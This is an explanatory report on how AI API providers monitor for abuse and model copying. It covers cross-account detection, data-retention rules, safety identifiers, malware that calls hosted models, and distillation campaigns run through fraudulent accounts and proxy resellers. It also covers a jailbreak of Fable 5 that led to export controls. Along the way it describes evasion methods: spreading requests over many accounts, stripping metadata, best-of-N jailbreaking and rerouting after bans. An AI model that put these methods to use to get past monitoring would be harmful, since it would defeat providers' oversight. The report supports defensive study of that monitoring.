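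A host can detect attackers more reliably from weeks of logs than from a single request. Suppose its software marks 2% of an ordinary user's requests as borderline, and 20% of an attacker's. One borderline request is weak evidence of an attack, because honest users send far more requests in total. After 100 requests, an ordinary user has about two borderline ones and an attacker has about 20. If the host flags every account with ten or more, it catches 99.8% of such attackers and wrongly flags about one ordinary user in 29,000.

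Suppose the attacker sends the same 100 requests from 100 accounts. About 20 of those accounts will each send one borderline request. If 10,000 honest people also send one request each, about 200 of them will also send a borderline one, so no account stands out. The host can find the attacker's total of 20 borderline requests only by working out that the 100 accounts belong together.

Real traffic is harder to classify than this example. A security researcher may send borderline requests all day and would look like the attacker.

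### Linking accounts, reviewing them and acting

Two accounts that share a phone number or a payment card probably have the same owner. OpenAI limits each phone number to three accounts, which also lets it link those accounts to each other. Google's researchers recommend checking network data too, because services that pool accounts leave recognisable traces there.

Attackers try to remove these links. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a Chinese espionage group that used relay software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. A relay can spread one operation's requests over many accounts, so each account's traffic looks modest. The researchers also found attackers using browsers that disguise the user's device.

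Software flags some harmless use and misses some abuse, so companies have people review some of the flagged material. Google may send a project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity" to authorised employees, who confirm or correct the software's judgement. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company lets only a small group of approved reviewers read retained conversations with its most capable models, and records each instance in a log that reviewers cannot alter.

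Penalties usually start small. Google may email the developer to ask about their use, then limit or suspend access, and it closes accounts only as a last resort. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach OpenAI's high-risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to GPT-5.

### Zero retention and Claude Fable 5

Some businesses pay for API access with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts or replies after answering. Hospitals, banks and law firms often want this because they handle confidential information. The provider can then carry out only the first stage of monitoring.

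On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering these terms by default for Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' data retention for both models and their later versions, including Fable 5.2, released in November. Older Claude models keep their previous terms. A zero-retention customer who calls Fable 5 gets an error until an administrator turns retention on, as Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains.

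Anthropic's reason is that some abuse is visible only across many requests. One example it gives is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. State espionage and data extortion can also look harmless one request at a time. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company adds that criminals have stolen business customers' credentials, and that it struggles to detect this without watching for abnormal traffic. It denies that it wanted the data for training.

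*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article written in August 2026, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test for AI models, wouldn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. The article also says that Anthropic can keep content it flags for up to two years, and that courts can demand stored data. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted.

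On 19 August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* to keep zero retention for its most advanced models, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated software looks for patterns across a customer's requests, while the text stays in storage the customer controls or under encryption keys OpenAI's staff don't have. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a suspected problem.

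Anthropic soon announced a similar plan, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 with zero retention until the plan was ready. In late November, Anthropic was still saying it would introduce the plan in phases, beginning in autumn 2026. Under the plan, alerts go to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This helps when someone has stolen a bank's API key, but it achieves little when the customer is the attacker. Anthropic still runs its immediate checks on traffic from customers who are temporarily exempt from retention.

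OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions are closer than the headline of Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) suggests. Both accept that checking single requests isn't enough for the strongest models. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for a specific model, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

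Under both plans, software can still read the text. As the August article notes, a program has to unlock and read a prompt to scan it, wherever the prompt is stored. These designs protect the text from the provider's employees, which may satisfy a bank's regulator, but the customer has to trust the provider's code.

### What free users give up

Free users don't take part in these negotiations. OpenAI grants zero retention only to approved customers, and Anthropic's June rule didn't affect people on its free chat plan because the company already stored their conversations.

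Google's 55-day rule applies to all Gemini API users, free and paid. The tiers differ in that Google uses free users' prompts to improve its products. It disconnects those prompts from the user's account, key and project before human reviewers see them, so they are of little use for tracing an abuser. Google uses the 55-day log for that, and says it uses the log only to enforce its policies, not to train models.

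Data protections can also depend on where the user lives. Google's May 2024 terms gave people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom the paid tier's data protections even when they used the service for free.

OpenRouter sorts its hosts into those that keep nothing, those that may keep prompts, but only to prevent abuse, and those that keep them for other periods and may train on them. Users can block hosts that train on prompts, with separate settings for free and paid models.

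### When the host did not make the model

When another company hosts an open-weight model, the model's developer doesn't receive the traffic. If someone uses Meta's Llama through NVIDIA's catalogue to write fraudulent emails, NVIDIA can see the requests but Meta can't.

Under section 2.7 of its trial terms, NVIDIA "may, but is not obligated to" block, monitor, scan or review what users send and receive. A user called Santrini quoted this section in the forum thread started by Madison89, and an NVIDIA employee then referred the participants to sections 2 and 3 of the terms without disputing the quotation. NVIDIA (2023) used the same phrase in its agreement for MONAI, a medical-imaging service, so it appears to be the company's standard wording.

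This permission allows less than it seems to, because NVIDIA by default doesn't keep content after a session ends. It can scan prompts during a session, but it can't compare them with prompts from earlier sessions unless it has announced wider data collection for that model. Its session metrics could still show that an account is in constant use, but not what its prompts contain.

Two paid catalogues that host Anthropic's closed models divide abuse monitoring differently. Google Cloud uses its own abuse monitoring to enforce Anthropic's terms on its customers. Customers who want Fable 5 there must also agree to share their data with Anthropic for monitoring. Amazon's catalogue, Bedrock, lets customers choose how it handles their data. AWS's *Data retention* explains that under the strictest setting, the company stores nothing and shares nothing with the model's developer. Fable 5 is unavailable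 under that setting because customers must permit retention and sharing for models whose developers require it.

Anthropic says the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. The statements are compatible if Anthropic examines the data where it is stored. Either way, the developer of a closed model can refuse to supply a host that won't monitor for abuse, which gives the developer a say in how the host treats users.

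Businesses that build on an API take on duties too. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules and for making any reports the law requires. That is reasonable for a hospital with a compliance department, but a two-person start-up may have nobody who could do this work.

### The user behind an aggregator

An aggregator adds another company between the person and the model. Suppose a student uses a homework app that calls OpenRouter, which sends the request to a host. The app's developer knows the student's login, OpenRouter knows the developer's account, and the host receives the prompt. By default, OpenRouter stores details such as the prompt's length but not its text, with exceptions for suspected child-abuse material and some hosts' safety rules. The host therefore lacks the account records for the prompts it receives,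 and OpenRouter may not have the text of those prompts.

When a host requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hash, a code that is the same each time but doesn't reveal the original name. According to OpenRouter, all of an app's users share one account-level identity unless the app adds a label for each user.

This can hide an abuser among an app's other users. For example, the earlier attacker, with 20 borderline requests out of 100, might use an app whose 10,000 honest users send ten requests each. Those users generate about 2,000 borderline requests, and that number commonly varies by 40 or more by chance, so the attacker's 20 would not stand out. If the host does notice a violation, it may block the shared identity, and everyone using the app loses access.

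OpenAI uses a safety identifier, a stable label that an app sends with each request to show which of its users made it. OpenAI advises developers to create the label by hashing an email address or internal user number, so that it contains no personal information. OpenAI can then count each user's requests separately, and it says the label helps the developer trace misuse to a particular user.

Vercel, a web-hosting company, is another intermediary that passes such labels on. According to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, it converts one label into the format that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta expects, and keeps it attached if the request moves to a different provider.

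Safety identifiers reliably link requests to a person only if the app assigns them honestly. OpenAI recommends them but doesn't require them, and a dishonest reseller could invent a new one for every request. The same person also has different identifiers in different apps. A mistaken block can be hard to undo, since OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier.

### Malware that calls hosted models

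Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes attackers deploying malware that uses AI while it runs. One program, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Gemini every hour to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the program was experimental and could not yet break into a device, and that Google had disabled the associated accounts and other assets.

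Another program, PROMPTSTEAL, did more damage and had reached Ukrainian targets. Google attributed it to the Russian state group APT28. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that PROMPTSTEAL used a Qwen model to generate commands for stealing documents. It reached the model through the API of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running models. Qwen is open-weight, so its Chinese developer, Alibaba, would not have received these requests, and whoever ran the model was responsible for monitoring them.

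PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to work out how to operate a victim's phone. The security company ESET discovered the program, and Google's researchers then examined it and disabled the assets behind it. The attackers had prepared for this by building in a way to send the program a new API key without reinstalling it.

Google also identified HONESTCUE, and its API use, by studying samples of the malware. The API use alone might never have exposed either HONESTCUE or PROMPTSPY. Google doesn't say whether the keys came from free, paid or stolen accounts. Flash-Lite has been available on Google's free tier, so PROMPTSPY's developers may have paid nothing for access.

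Other misuse was manual. A group that Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all the accounts it had researched. A search for someone's work email is unremarkable on its own, but these searches became evidence of misuse when Google could compare them with the later attack on the same people.

Gemini's safety systems caught some users more directly. A Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week and triggered those systems when it tried to create prohibited tools. Gemini refused, and Google disabled the group's assets. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts about software flaws, a pattern that would show up in an account's history but not in a single request.

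Trial offers also attract such groups. Google's researchers saw another Chinese group try to use a program that passes the phone check, registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The aim was to use the premium plans without paying.

### Stolen keys

An API key works for whoever holds it, so a thief gets the victim's models, limits and reputation with the host, and the host bills the victim for the thief's usage.

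Google's researchers describe "a thriving black market" in stolen API keys. Attackers regularly steal them from poorly secured copies of One API and New API, open-source programs that manage access to several AI services. These programs are popular in countries with heavy censorship, so some of the victims are people who already had trouble getting access.

In late March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects software to many AI providers. The group planted code in LiteLLM and other projects to steal cloud credentials, and made money by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. Google's researchers warned that the attack could also expose many AI keys, but did not say how many keys criminals had used.

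Products advertised as having their own AI can also run on stolen or misused access to other models. Criminals advertised Xanthorox as a private, self-hosted model for writing malware. Google found that Xanthorox ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and disabled the accounts and projects it identified. Google discusses Xanthorox alongside the trade in stolen keys but doesn't say that Xanthorox's own keys were stolen.

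### What identity adds

A ban is harder to evade when the host knows who the user is. OpenAI warns developers that blocking a safety identifier works only if they can stop the blocked person from opening a new account. Phone and document checks make it harder to open a new account.

Identity checks can also help a host connect requests scattered across accounts. If the host allows one account per person, the attacker with 100 accounts needs 100 identities. Otherwise, the attacker has to send everything from a single account, where ten borderline requests trigger an alert. A verified name, or a hashed label that an app can trace to a user, also gives investigators somewhere to start.

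But verifying a developer's name doesn't show the host what the developer is doing. HONESTCUE's prompt would look just as innocent coming from a developer who had shown a passport, so the host still has to find the misuse in behaviour or learn of it from outside. If a key is stolen, the verified name belongs to the victim. The host's best clue is then a change in the account's behaviour, and it can use the name to warn the victim.

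## Do account controls stop large-scale copying of models?

Copying a model through its API takes far more requests than writing one piece of malware, so it tests how well limits on individual accounts work against someone who controls thousands of them. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The developer writes prompts that exercise a skill, such as repairing software, collects the teacher's answers, discards the poor ones, and trains the student to produce the rest.

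AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for their customers, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A company distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen words, while an outsider usually gets little more than the text.

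Using a model's outputs to build a competing system isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation from November. It describes a 2024 project in which Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

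One account could collect 5,000 answers in 250 days at 20 requests per day, or in about two hours at 40 requests per minute. A project of that size doesn't need a network of fake accounts. The campaigns that worry American AI companies are much larger, some by a factor of thousands.

### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic measured the activity in "exchanges", each presumably a prompt and its reply.

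| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; replies that avoid censored topics | Synchronised traffic; shared payment methods; request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
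| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its product plans |

Some of these exchanges supplied more than text to imitate. DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and a developer can use such scores in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Other prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have produced it, which gives the student model a method to learn as well as an answer.

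Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with "high confidence", using internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic's announcement describes this evidence but omits the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

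Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got around this through proxy resellers, businesses that sell access to a model through accounts they control, usually against the provider's terms. One reseller ran a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The accounts were spread across Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single ban or company could shut the network down.

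### About 690 exchanges per account

The three totals add up to about 16.5 million exchanges, or roughly 690 per account. If each exchange is one request, an account needs 35 days to make its share at 20 RPD, or about 17 minutes at 40 RPM. The accounts can run in parallel, so all 24,000 could finish in the same time. Per-account limits therefore slow such a campaign but do not prevent it.

These limits apply to Google's and NVIDIA's free tiers, not to the Claude accounts involved. At 40 requests per minute, ten accounts running continuously could make 16.5 million requests in 29 days, so an operator would hardly need a network.

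The average also hides wide differences. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means 200 to 1,000 accounts, each made an average of 3,400 to 17,000 requests. At 20 RPD, this would have taken 170 to 850 days, so a low daily limit would have disrupted Moonshot's campaign much more than the average suggests. At that limit, Moonshot would have needed nearly 4,900 accounts to finish in 35 days. At 40 RPM, an account could make even 17,000 requests in about seven hours.

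A later case is a better test because its dates are known. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter of 10 June 2026 to two US senators, in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the operators targeted Claude's software engineering and agentic reasoning skills.

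Over those 45 days, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a moderately busy person might make. If all the accounts had lasted the full period, a limit of 20 requests per day would have held them to 22.5 million exchanges, a cut of about a fifth. The operators could have made up the difference with 7,000 more accounts. Phone codes for those accounts would cost about $1,800 at the average US price of 26 cents, although codes for Claude may cost more.

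### Was the access free?

Anthropic did not say in February how much of the access was free. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, which suggests that at least some were paid accounts.

Anthropic said that people most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations to set up fraudulent accounts. AI companies often give these groups discounts or credit, as Anthropic does with its research grants, but Anthropic did not say whether the accounts in these campaigns had received any. The merchants who register accounts to collect Anthropic's $5 credit show that free credit can supply the resale market, but they do not show that it was used in these campaigns.

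In September 2026, US security agencies reported that Chinese AI companies copy models through paid accounts, buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Because a subscription has a flat price, heavy shared use makes each answer cheaper. A provider may therefore lose money on such a customer even if it offers no free access.

Free API tiers are a less likely source for copying the strongest models, because they generally exclude them. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot copied does, however, include Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which Google offered free by API in 2025, within daily limits. It also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run on its own computers. These entries do not show how Moonshot got access to the models. Claude appears to have no free API tier beyond trial credit and grants, so closing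 other companies' free tiers would not have stopped the campaigns to copy it.

### The US agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, published an advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They accused Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies Anthropic had named in February of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

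The advisory describes operations designed to keep running despite bans. The companies spread their requests across developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators and proxy resellers known as "transfer stations". If a provider blocks one route, software moves the traffic to another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and balanced the load among them, and that some operators automatically strip identifying metadata from requests.

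The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, but parts of their case are weaker than that. SecureWorld points out that they infer the Chinese government knows about the distillation, and present no direct evidence that the state directs it.

There is also a problem with the agencies' dates. They say that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so those two models can't explain R1's original success, though DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3.

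### What the accused companies and Chinese officials reply

The sharpest public dispute is over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop it and had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3, and joked that training a frontier model so quickly deserved a Guinness World Record. Wallstreetcn reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

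Xia counted from 1 July, but Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3. A developer can also add another model's outputs late in training, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed to train K3 on Fable's answers from the start. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The short interval limits how much Fable's answers could have contributed to K3, but it doesn't rule out that they did.

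Outside researchers also objected that the US government had shown no evidence for its claim, and some credited K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The agencies repeated the accusation in September, saying Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3.

China's commerce ministry rejects the accusations. In its first response, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, it called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to act against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes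 U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers have built products on Chinese open models. This supports the ministry's point that borrowing is common, but using a model its developer has published is different from opening fraudulent accounts to access a closed one.

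In private, Chinese officials took a softer line. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

Anthropic's accusation also drew mockery in the United States. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that the company had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries for training. The settlement may make Anthropic less sympathetic, but it has no bearing on whether the fraudulent accounts existed.

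### How much does the copying contribute?

AsiaOne reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These documents show distillation spreading from academic experiments into industry, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models in a 2025 paper. The Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but its documents contain no instructions for companies to distil American models.

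These records are good evidence that at least some Chinese developers learn from American models. They are weaker evidence for the specific accusations, because a published paper that used GPT-4o does not show that anyone opened thousands of fake accounts.

People who accept that the copying happened disagree about how much it mattered. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Kratsios himself doubted that distilled models' abilities would last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

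Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* favours sanctions but concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improves a model. The benefit probably depends on which skill the developer copies and how well it uses the data.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copied data helped either. At 2,000 tokens per reply, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would yield 300 million tokens and MiniMax's 13 million would yield 26 billion. DeepSeek's token total is tiny for training a frontier model, but its exchanges number 30 times the answers the Shanghai researchers selected. A few thousand well-chosen solutions or grades may improve a student model more than millions of routine replies. Only the developer can compare the model with and without the copied data, and none of the accused companies has published such a comparison.

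### Which defences have evidence behind them?

Detecting coordinated accounts can expose large-scale copying. Anthropic looks for repetition across accounts, such as variations on a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest distillation. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign this way while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

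MiniMax had made over 13 million exchanges by the time Anthropic published its findings, and a ban does not recover answers that a company has already saved. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because the answer to one expensive query can be reused many times. To prevent copying, a host has to act before the company obtains the useful answers.

The known cases may also have been easier to trace. Anthropic traced DeepSeek and Moonshot partly through metadata that led to their employees, and the automatic stripping of metadata that the agencies describe would remove such clues. The agencies suggest watching for accounts that use far more than is normal for their subscription, or that reach their usage limit as soon as they open. An operator with 25,000 accounts can avoid both signals by using each account lightly. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher,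 told the US Senate in April that companies' efforts against misuse had met with "mixed success", and that there is a trade-off between stricter prevention and easy access.

Sharing information between companies has helped identify who is behind copying campaigns. Anthropic says partners' observations corroborated some of its findings, and it now shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The White House said in April that it would share intelligence too. Sharing should help most against resellers who use several providers, because each provider sees only part of the traffic. There is less evidence that it stops a campaign. SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established system for exchanging information as the agencies want, and that the advisory does not specify who would run such a system or what legal protection its members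 would have.

Stricter sign-up checks have the most discouraging record. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational, security-research and start-up accounts. The Alibaba campaign began two months later. By Anthropic's count, it used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts and produced more exchanges than the three earlier campaigns combined. The new checks may have made those accounts more expensive or pushed the operators towards other routes, but they did not stop the operators from getting the accounts. Honest students, researchers and founders who apply for the accounts with stricter verification have to pass the checks too.

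The agencies recommend altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. According to SecureWorld, a provider might shorten the model's reasoning, present a different correct method or vary the style, without telling the account holder. The copied data would be less useful, and the distiller might not realise that it needed new accounts. Anthropic was developing safeguards of this kind in February, but its announcement reports no results, and SecureWorld's account of the advisory mentions no test. The agencies also say that distillers check the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures.

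Silently degrading the answers sent to suspected distillers can also harm honest users. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its software catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The provider would then degrade answers for 22,500 distillers' accounts and 9,750 honest ones, so about 30% of the flagged accounts would be honest. A customer whose account is closed by mistake can complain, but one who unknowingly gets worse answers may publish a faulty test of the model or abandon a product that would have worked. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, but providers would first have to recognise them, which is difficult because a large evaluation, like distillation, sends thousands of similar prompts.

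Just Security argues that none of these measures changes the incentives, because operators replace banned accounts within hours and the companies that benefit face almost no penalty. It proposes export restrictions and then financial sanctions on the companies, their staff and the resellers. Sanctions could apply to a company no matter how many accounts it opens, but the government would first need evidence that the accounts were used on its behalf. Much of that evidence would have to come from the providers' monitoring.

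## What happened when a government limited access by nationality?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, a much broader restriction than sanctions on particular companies. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how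 to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials, according to an Axios report cited by the law firm Steptoe.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

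The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Within hours, the company disabled both models for all customers, though its older models stayed available.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later reported that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Kimi is Chinese, so if Anthropic is right, the order denied foreign attackers little of what Amazon had demonstrated. However, these tests don't show what a better jailbreak might have unlocked.

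*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to decide such cases. A government could restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic assumed the first test in its objection. Restricting an ability that is available everywhere hurts US companies and does little to stop a determined attacker. But nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Hoefer adds that the broader test is easier to administer, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do.

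Hoefer also mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. Such a fear would explain the focus on foreigners better than the jailbreak does, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal.

### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

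Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request to Fable, the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

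Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- early access to test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

These terms concern the models and their safeguards. Anthropic announced no check on users' nationality as a condition of the return.

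### When does using a model count as an export?

US export rules cover technical information as well as goods. If an engineer in California gives controlled chip designs to a colleague from India on a work visa, the law can treat that as a "deemed export" to India, even though the designs never leave the building. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule, which applies to any "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. US citizens and lawful permanent residents (green-card holders) are not foreign persons under these rules.

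The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has often sent such letters to restrict chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic could in principle have applied for licences, but it would have needed them for every foreign user.

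Lawyers doubted that answering a prompt releases anything the rules cover. Rozenshtein considers whether Commerce might have been trying to control the model's weights, its outputs or access to the running model.

The weights (the model's trained parameters) are the clearest case, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But customers never receive the weights, which stay on the host's servers, so controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

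An output might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop something the rules already restrict, such as a tool for cyberattacks. But Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce's letter covered the models themselves and didn't identify any such outputs.

Access is the hardest to fit into the export control rules. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law didn't cover such use.

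The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology because it allows distillation. Harvard Law Review cites object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as a counterexample. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code. The distillation argument also applies much better to a campaign of millions of exchanges than to a student asking one question.

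Another problem is that the order covered people from every country, but one of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited, a rule about military-intelligence uses, applies only to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other ground was a broader power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

Some lawyers were more sympathetic. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) finds the government's case persuasive because export law has long covered intangible technology, and stopping a transfer before settling the technical dispute is cautious. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but it assumes that using the model is a transfer.

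Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, and no court settled the question.

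### Why Anthropic could not separate its users

Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The table shows how little an ordinary account reveals about nationality and what identity documents would add.

| Information | What it shows | Does it establish nationality? |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | The user controls a mailbox | No. People of any nationality can open one |
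| Phone number | The user can receive a code at that number | No. Visitors can buy local SIM cards, and vendors sell codes for US numbers |
| Payment card | Usually the country of the issuing bank | No. Banks also serve foreign residents |
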